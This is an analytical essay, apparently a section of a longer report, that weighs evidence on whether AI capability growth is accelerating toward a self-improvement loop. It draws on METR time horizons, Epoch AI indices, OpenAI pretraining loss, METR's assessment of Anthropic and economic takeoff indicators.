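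In markets, the waves are supposed to come from traders who alternately imitate and try to outguess each other. Runchey suggests that AI companies may similarly alternate between racing to release models and pausing to absorb the results. The method is appealing because it can fail before the critical date arrives. Evenly spaced releases or an m outside the range from 0 to 1 would count against it.

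Li and colleagues find that the Good process, a model of a self-improvement loop, produces such waves by itself. Each improvement speeds up all later research by the same factor, and this kind of repetition generates log-periodic patterns. But when each improvement doubles capability, the waves' relative size is about 3 in 10^15. Telling waves that small from chance would take something like 10^29 observed improvements.

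The waves reach 11% only if each improvement makes research ten times as fast. With ε at 0.39, that would require a single improvement to make AI about 370 times as capable. For ω between 6 and 8, the formula gives waves of at most about 0.1%. The calculation also averages over many possible histories and measures time backwards from the true date of the singularity, which an observer wouldn't know.

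The Good process contains no competing companies, so real AI progress could still show log-periodic waves if companies race and pause as Runchey describes. But those waves would be evidence about competition rather than about an accelerating loop. Such a loop could reach its singularity without any visible waves, so their absence would not rule one out.

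## Whether measured AI capability has sped up

The public record of AI capability covers a few years of model releases, scored on several measures. On a logarithmic axis, an accelerating self-improvement loop should appear as a curve that keeps getting steeper. Most of the measures have risen faster since about 2024 than before, but so far a jump followed by a steeper straight line fits them best.

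### Time horizons

When METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. METR added that the pace might have quickened in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but this estimate was based on only six models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's early 2026 update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

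Models released since 2023 give a doubling time in between, the 131 days (4.3 months) that Tadepalli used. The later the starting date, the shorter the doubling time. A single increase in the growth rate in 2024 would produce this pattern, because a period that starts earlier includes more of the slow years, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that growth is still accelerating.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure is near the low end, there was hardly any progress between the two models. The interval is wide because METR had very few long tasks, and for many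 of those it had only guesses of how long a person would take. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that much too low.

Errors in the human times matter less for the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with those errors included. A plausible systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the measured times for the long tasks would be shorter than a typical engineer would need, and the true growth would be faster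 than measured.

METR's estimate of the slope of the time-horizon trend depends on its assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

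GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The best models therefore crossed most of the easy stretch around when the doubling time fell, so some of the bend in 2024 may come from the tasks rather than the models. The easy stretch can't explain the growth since GPT-5, because all of that growth is above it.

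METR added the last model to its original plot in May 2026. Its next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review story, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It gives the older plot's doubling time as four months, but if growth had kept accelerating since 2024, the doubling time should have been well below 3.5 months by then.

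### The S-curve dispute

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its inflection point, where the curve is steepest, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025.

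Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But the comparison favours the S-curve, because they fitted it to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable. Measuring errors in minutes also gives the latest models nearly all the weight. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137-minute horizon adds 188 to the sum of squared errors, while a 50% error on GPT-4's 4-minute horizon adds only 4.

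Later models provide a fairer test. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The inflection point was in June, two months before GPT-5 came out, so the curve's height there was below GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes, and its ceiling is below about four and a half hours. The table compares this ceiling with two exponentials that start from GPT-5 and run for six months, to the release of Opus 4.6.

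| | Time horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| S-curve of Ge and colleagues | Below 4.5 hours, then and later |
| Doubling every 7 months | 4.1 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 7.5 hours |
| Opus 4.6, as measured | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The measured interval excludes both the S-curve and METR's original seven-month trend; the METR trend was too slow. The comparison is inexact because METR had enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228. Still, Opus 4.5 had already reached about five hours, and it came out in the same month as the last model Ge and colleagues included.

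They also proposed a second model, which could be right even if the simple S-curve is wrong. It multiplies a base capability, which comes from pretraining, by a reasoning capability, which comes from training models to work through a problem step by step before they answer. That training began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each capability follows its own S-curve. When one levels off and another takes over, their product can look exponential for years, but the growth ends if no new technology arrives.

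In the fit, base capability reached its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning reached its own in June 2026. If that were right, progress should have started to slow in the second half of 2026, but METR's November report found no slowdown. Ge and colleagues had also assumed that base models had reached a plateau because further scaling was too expensive, but OpenAI's pretraining started improving quickly again in early 2026. Their forecast has failed so far, though they never presented it as rigorous. They called continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it were. They were right that a few years of data cannot rule out a plateau.

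### Combined indices

The most careful published test for a break in the trend is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The curves included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a hyperbola. To compare them, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest results, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated. This penalises a curve that is flexible enough to fit the past but predicts badly.

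Three of the measures had sped up since 2023: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted them best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. Because all three measures are logarithmic, this result means that exponential growth became faster once and then continued at a constant rate. But several steadily steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not estimate the growth rate precisely.

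The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies haven't focused their training on such conditions, which may explain the result. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break.

It is hard to tell from the index scores whether progress has sped up again more recently. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the record rose from 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November, a rate of 13 points a year. It then reached 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a rate of 19 points a year. The later rate is nearly 50% higher, but each score is uncertain by about two points either way, so the true later rate could be anything from roughly 8 to 29 points a year, which is consistent with a steady 13.

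The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts begun in 2024, that the 2024 break in the overall record was due to OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, and it then held most of the records. Anthropic's rate didn't change that year, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, and the best available models did not speed up twice to four times the original pace.

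METR examined the break in Anthropic's trend using its access to AECI, an index Anthropic uses for its own models, including unreleased ones. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR had argued against a jump alone as the explanation. A reader redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that a jump with Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep, also matched the scores well. Both descriptions include a steeper line, but neither requires a growth rate that is still rising.

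### Pretraining loss

The sharpest break in any public record is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, and Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Equivalently, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. According to the fitted lines, loss fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than it had from 2022 to the break.

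Researchers would normally expect progress to slow. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss falls as a power law when developers increase model size, training data and computing power. Suppose, as an invented example, that tenfold more computing power removes 11% of the loss that training can still remove. If that removable loss starts at 1, three tenfold increases bring it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.70. Each increase takes ten times as much computing power as the last and reduces the loss by a little less. If computing power grows by a constant percentage every year, the loss therefore falls more and more slowly.

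Under a power law, loss can fall seven times as fast only if effective computing power, which counts both chips and better software, doubles at least seven times as often. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), says that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

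Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collects several doubts. Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. The new method has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the first line too flat. It can't have caused the steep fall after February 2026, because it came two years earlier.

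The flat line is stranger than the steep one. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line mostly shows OpenAI catching up. Averaged over the whole record, loss fell by about 0.045 a year, only twice the early rate.

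Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, fits the explanation that OpenAI was catching up. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss, which was measured on different text, also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss curve should flatten within the next few models. If the curve stays as steep through 2027, catching up will no longer be a good explanation.

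Neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026. This is puzzling because a model that predicts text better should usually be more capable. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a note on 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem, and gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from reasoning at first and from pretraining later, in which case overall capability could have grown steadily while its source changed.

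A comparison of two OpenAI models supports the first half of this account. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Detecting both the 2024 speed-up and the 2026 break required tracking loss as well as the capability indices, because most of the speed-up did not appear in loss and the break did not appear in the indices.

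### The cost of a fixed score

Roodman and Bye estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, so it halves roughly every three months. If the same rate applied to AI systems that do research, a fixed budget would buy about 13 times as many of them each year as the year before.

However, a single average rate describes a steady exponential, so it can't show whether the decline is getting faster. That would require comparing the declines in successive years for scores of similar difficulty. A 13-fold fall in one year and a 26-fold fall in the next would be a speed-up. Even then, the cause might not be better software, because prices also depend on chip costs and on how much profit companies are willing to give up. And the price of an old score measures how quickly a known ability becomes cheap, which can happen quickly even when new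 abilities arrive slowly.

### One bend or continuing acceleration

The evidence for some speed-up since 2023 is strong. The slopes of the time horizon and of Epoch AI's index both rose and stayed higher, which a jump alone doesn't explain. The time horizons, the index and the mathematics tests all fit exponential growth whose rate increased once. Only the loss record suggests a second and much larger change, in 2026, and that record comes mainly from one company.

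Strong continuing acceleration would already be obvious. In the worked example of a self-improvement loop, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If time horizons had followed that pattern from the start of 2024, with a first doubling of 3.5 months, they would have become infinite in the spring of 2025. Weak acceleration is much harder to rule out. If each doubling took 95% as long as the last, the doubling time would be about 2.4 months after seven doublings. With intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, nobody could distinguish that from a steady 3.5 months. A loop that started accelerating in mid-2026 would also be too recent to detect.

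### Rival causes

Reasoning training is the best-supported explanation for the 2024 acceleration. The timing matches, the gains appeared without lower loss, and they were largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that several changes happened in those months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, so the split between reasoning models and other models is imperfect.

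This cause could produce a temporary speed-up. Companies at first used far less computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so they could multiply the amount quickly without a matching rise in their total budgets. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computing power as pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, and the slope should fall back. There is no sign in METR's report of November 2026 that this has happened yet.

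More computing power can also create a jump by itself. A company that spends unusually heavily on one model reaches capabilities earlier than it otherwise would, but it can't repeat the same increase with every release. Better data could also cause a jump. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment used very little computing power by current standards, so the proportions may differ in large models. More and better code in the training data could still lower OpenAI's loss without an equal gain elsewhere, because OpenAI measures that loss on its own code.

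The tests may exaggerate the speed-up. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures all lean towards mathematics and programming, so they are not independent evidence. In METR's newer tasks, according to Newsroom America, AI systems had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the results useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The speed-up on checkable tasks is real, but progress on other work may have sped up much less.

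Of the possible causes of a speed-up, AI's own help with research would matter most for Good's argument. EconoTimes reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of Anthropic's speed-up, though METR cited no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist objects that Anthropic's speed-up looks just like OpenAI's a year earlier, when AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused it, and suspects the cause was large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI.

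## Signs inside AI research and in the economy

A capability curve can show that progress has sped up, but not why. Suppose two AI companies' systems both start to improve twice as fast. One company is buying chips faster than before. The other buys chips at its old rate, but its best AI system now does much of the research. Their curves look the same, although only the second company has anything like Good's loop.

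An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research, and the better AI that results to speed it up further. To detect this, an observer has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI's help, then repeat the estimate for the next generation of AI to see whether the help has grown. Outsiders can see very little of this, so the best evidence so far comes from investigators whom a company let in.

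### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic's AI capabilities were growing faster and how much of any speed-up came from AI. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

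Anthropic showed METR data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could date each model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. That date is more useful than the public release date because a model can start helping with research as soon as staff have it.

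Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up on AECI, Anthropic's own index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the test tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

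The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the pace of progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay points out that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and infers that each pair shares a base model. If so, the unreleased models add less independent evidence than they would if they all had separate base models.

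### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and the effects of the different causes add together, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

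The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic staff disagreed on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas because of AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Another possible cause, which nostalgebraist suspects, is Anthropic's late adoption of large-scale reasoning training. A company can adopt such training without increasing its total computing power any faster, so ruling out compute growth does not rule out this cause. METR saw how much computing power went into each kind of training and could have checked, but readers can't.

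Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they also cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders are therefore least able to check that attribution, which is the finding that bears most directly on Good's argument.

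Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which might have shown whether chips moved from one to the other. It adds that METR took no payment but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

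Anthropic might also have an interest in seeming close to an intelligence explosion. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that big AI companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

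But Anthropic reported a smaller speed-up in public than in private, which a company exaggerating for publicity would be unlikely to do. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, the confidential version put the central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Cotra, the July version of the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the increase plausibly due to AI.

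The assessment is therefore good evidence that Anthropic sped up, and moderate evidence that AI was the main cause. It isn't evidence that the loop has passed its critical point, because METR compared one period with another, and a single lasting increase in speed would fit that comparison. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives this as a reason to treat the result as significant despite its limits.

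### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

AI progress comes from more training compute and better software. AI assistance speeds up only the software part, so software has to advance more than twice as fast for total progress to double. If each part had supplied half of the old pace and compute kept growing as before, software would have to advance three times as fast.

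Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in software progress, or ninefold in this case. The table applies the same two assumptions to other values in METR's range.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
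| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 times as much |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 9 times as much |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 25 times as much |

Cotra's estimate is about tenfold, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find during the months of faster progress. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in October, estimating that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But the figure came from emoji votes in informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The two figures also agree only if the doubling is used. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4, the labour figure drops to about three, and the staff's estimate looks far too high.

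Cotra's reasoning implies that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed, because human staff grow at roughly the old rate and faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI's contribution could therefore be rising all the time even if the capability curve bends once and then runs straight.

### Counting the work that AI does

Companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. At OpenAI, AI agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

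These figures relate more directly than benchmark scores to the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, but neither is an estimate of r, which depends on how much software improves when research effort doubles. A company could hand all its research to AI and still have an r below 1 if each improvement made the next one hard enough to find.

Anthropic's 26% also differs from s, AI's share of research effort, which would have to pass a critical level before the loop accelerated. The figure could overestimate s, because the tasks AI takes over first may be the easiest. But AI also helps with work that people supervise closely, which would make 26% too low.

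Two data points are also too few to support a forecast. A straight line through them reaches 50% in about January 2027, while a logistic curve reaches it within two months of August 2026. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI research and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027.

OpenAI's figure describes labour, so it can be roughly converted into a speedup in software progress. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, total research labour would be 4.1 times the human part. Software progress would then be about twice as fast if labour has a weight of one half in research, and 1.6 times as fast if it has a weight of one third, as Ho and Whitfill assumed in one case. Treating the workdays as equal is generous, because several agents may spend theirs on the same bad idea.

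Computer code is even easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Faster coding can speed up research only to the extent that coding was slowing it down. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI made coding instant and nothing else changed, they could complete at most twice as many projects. In practice they would also have to wait for training runs.

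Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless tried to work out what eight times as much code implies. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, those same researchers could at most double their code output, however fast the AI was. An eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had taken at least seven eighths of their time. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard economic model considered, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. According to one reply to Kwa, the condition about the value of code could fail because people test more ideas in code when code is easier to produce, but may find good ideas only about as often as before.

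Asking people how much AI helps them is not much better. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey reported that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and their speed by 3. The two figures can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing by hand. METR had reason to suspect that even the value figures were too high. In May, METR criticised a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR said that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

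*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a deeper disagreement at an expert workshop. Some observers see AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others see AI as just another mundane software tool. The figures in the last few paragraphs are consistent with both views because none of those figures measures whether better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the research getting harder.

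### Measurements that would bear on the loop

Generation time, the gap between successive models, is the most basic of these measurements. A company could record the date when each new model becomes available to its researchers and how much faster they work with it. Both are needed because twelve monthly upgrades of 10% compound to about the same gain as one threefold improvement a year. If the upgrades stay equally large while the gaps between them shrink, the feedback loop is speeding up. The shortest achievable gap also matters, since growth can't become infinite at a finite date if every generation takes some minimum time.

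An observer could track how capable a model a company can train each quarter with a fixed amount of computing power. If capability rose faster and faster, more chips, the most obvious other explanation, could not be the cause, although more staff or better data still might be. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them.

The cleanest test would bar a random group of researchers from using AI and compare their progress with everyone else's. METR has run such trials with software developers, but they are becoming hard to conduct (METR, 2026). Developers now avoid submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way. If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will understate AI's effect. METR hopes that shorter, more intensive experiments will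 get more developers to follow the rules.

A variant would test whether the help grows from one model generation to the next. Some teams would use this year's model, some last year's and some none, all with equal computing budgets. If each new model sped up the work more than the last, that would be direct evidence of feedback. Estimating r would also require measuring how much the teams' extra work improved the next model.

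### Tests for an economic singularity

An explosion in AI capability should eventually show up in economic data, which are public and go back decades. In a 2015 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the world was approaching an economic singularity, a boundary beyond which advances in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. He concluded that it was not, and he reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2021, writing that "the economic singularity is not near".

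The idea behind the tests is that human labour limits ordinary growth. If machines can replace people in almost everything, an economy can build more machines with the output of the ones it has. Output then grows in proportion to the stock of machines, which gives exponential growth, and better technology on top of that makes the growth rate itself rise. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* lists Nordhaus's six signs:

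1. Capital, such as machines and software, easily replaces labour.
2. Productivity growth rises.
3. Capital's share of income rises.
4. The amount of capital per unit of output rises, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
5. Computers and other information technology make up a growing share of capital.
6. More productivity growth escapes the standard economic accounts.

The Stanford team uses the second, third and fifth signs. It leaves out the ease of replacing labour and the unrecorded productivity growth because both are hard to measure regularly. It also leaves out capital per unit of output because it is unclear whether the ratio would rise or fall. The ratio might rise if machines accumulate before they are good enough to raise output much, but in full takeoff it would fall because each machine would produce more.

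The tracker follows twelve indicators for the United States, including several additions. For each one, the team fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulates what would have happened if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A value in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of takeoff, the next 15% as mild evidence, and the bottom 20% as evidence against it. These were the readings in June 2026.

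| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of business equipment; software's share of software and R&D capital; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in labour productivity, in total factor productivity and in energy use; real interest rates; capital's share across the whole supply chain, both in electronics and in the highest-scoring industry |
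| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford team saw no decisive evidence of takeoff. Five of its twelve indicators reached "mild" or "strong", when two or three would be expected to do so by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But several of the five overlap, and the two "strong" readings are weaker evidence than the label suggests, because both indicators were already rising long before modern AI. The comparison assumes a flat line after 2010, so the continuation of an old trend counts as evidence. The team chose this deliberately so that lasting trends would register, but it means that, as with an alarm set for exponential growth, a trend that is not new can set the tracker off. Growth in output and productivity had not changed, as it would have to in a takeoff.

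Faster output growth alone would not be enough to show an intelligence explosion, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not the systems inside ever improve themselves. An observer would have to separate spending on AI from the work AI does.

The revenue of AI companies responds sooner. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined revenue can grow super-exponentially even if no company speeds up, because the faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's share was rising. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10%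 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, but never more than tenfold in a year. Revenue also pays for more chips, so rising revenue can itself make capability grow faster.

### Why economic signs may come late

A company can use a new model for its own research months before it sells access. Customers then need time to reorganise their work around it, and official statistics take longer still to show the effect. An effect that starts small can also go unnoticed at first, even if it grows very fast. If AI's work added 0.01% to output this year and that contribution grew tenfold each year, it would add 0.09 percentage points to growth next year, 0.9 the year after and 9 in the third year. Economists would probably overlook the first increase and might disagree about the second. Christiano's definition depends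 on world output doubling, so a takeoff driven by software alone could be over before anyone had confirmed it by that measure.

Real interest rates might give an earlier sign, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in five years has less reason to save today and will lend only at a higher rate. In June 2026 real rates were high but within their historical range. We can infer only that investors were not betting heavily on an explosion.

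Naam found a 33-fold gap between extrapolated time horizons and OpenAI's internal one. This suggests that AI may be much worse at real work than at tests, which would be a simpler explanation for why the economic data show little effect from AI. If the gap stayed fixed and AI's time horizon doubled every four months, the effects would be delayed by only about 20 months, but Naam's figures also show the gap widening.

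The best reply is that Good's loop requires AI to be good at AI research, not at work in general. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that METR's findings make AI research look more like mathematics, where AI excels, than like running a business, where it still struggles. If so, an explosion could begin while most of the economy changed little. Naam's comparison counts against this reply to some extent, because OpenAI's internal work presumably includes much AI research. METR's doubling also applies to well-specified tasks. A loop that mainly improves AI at such tasks would speed up AI research only as long as the research consists of them, and choosing which experiment to run next may not be such a task.
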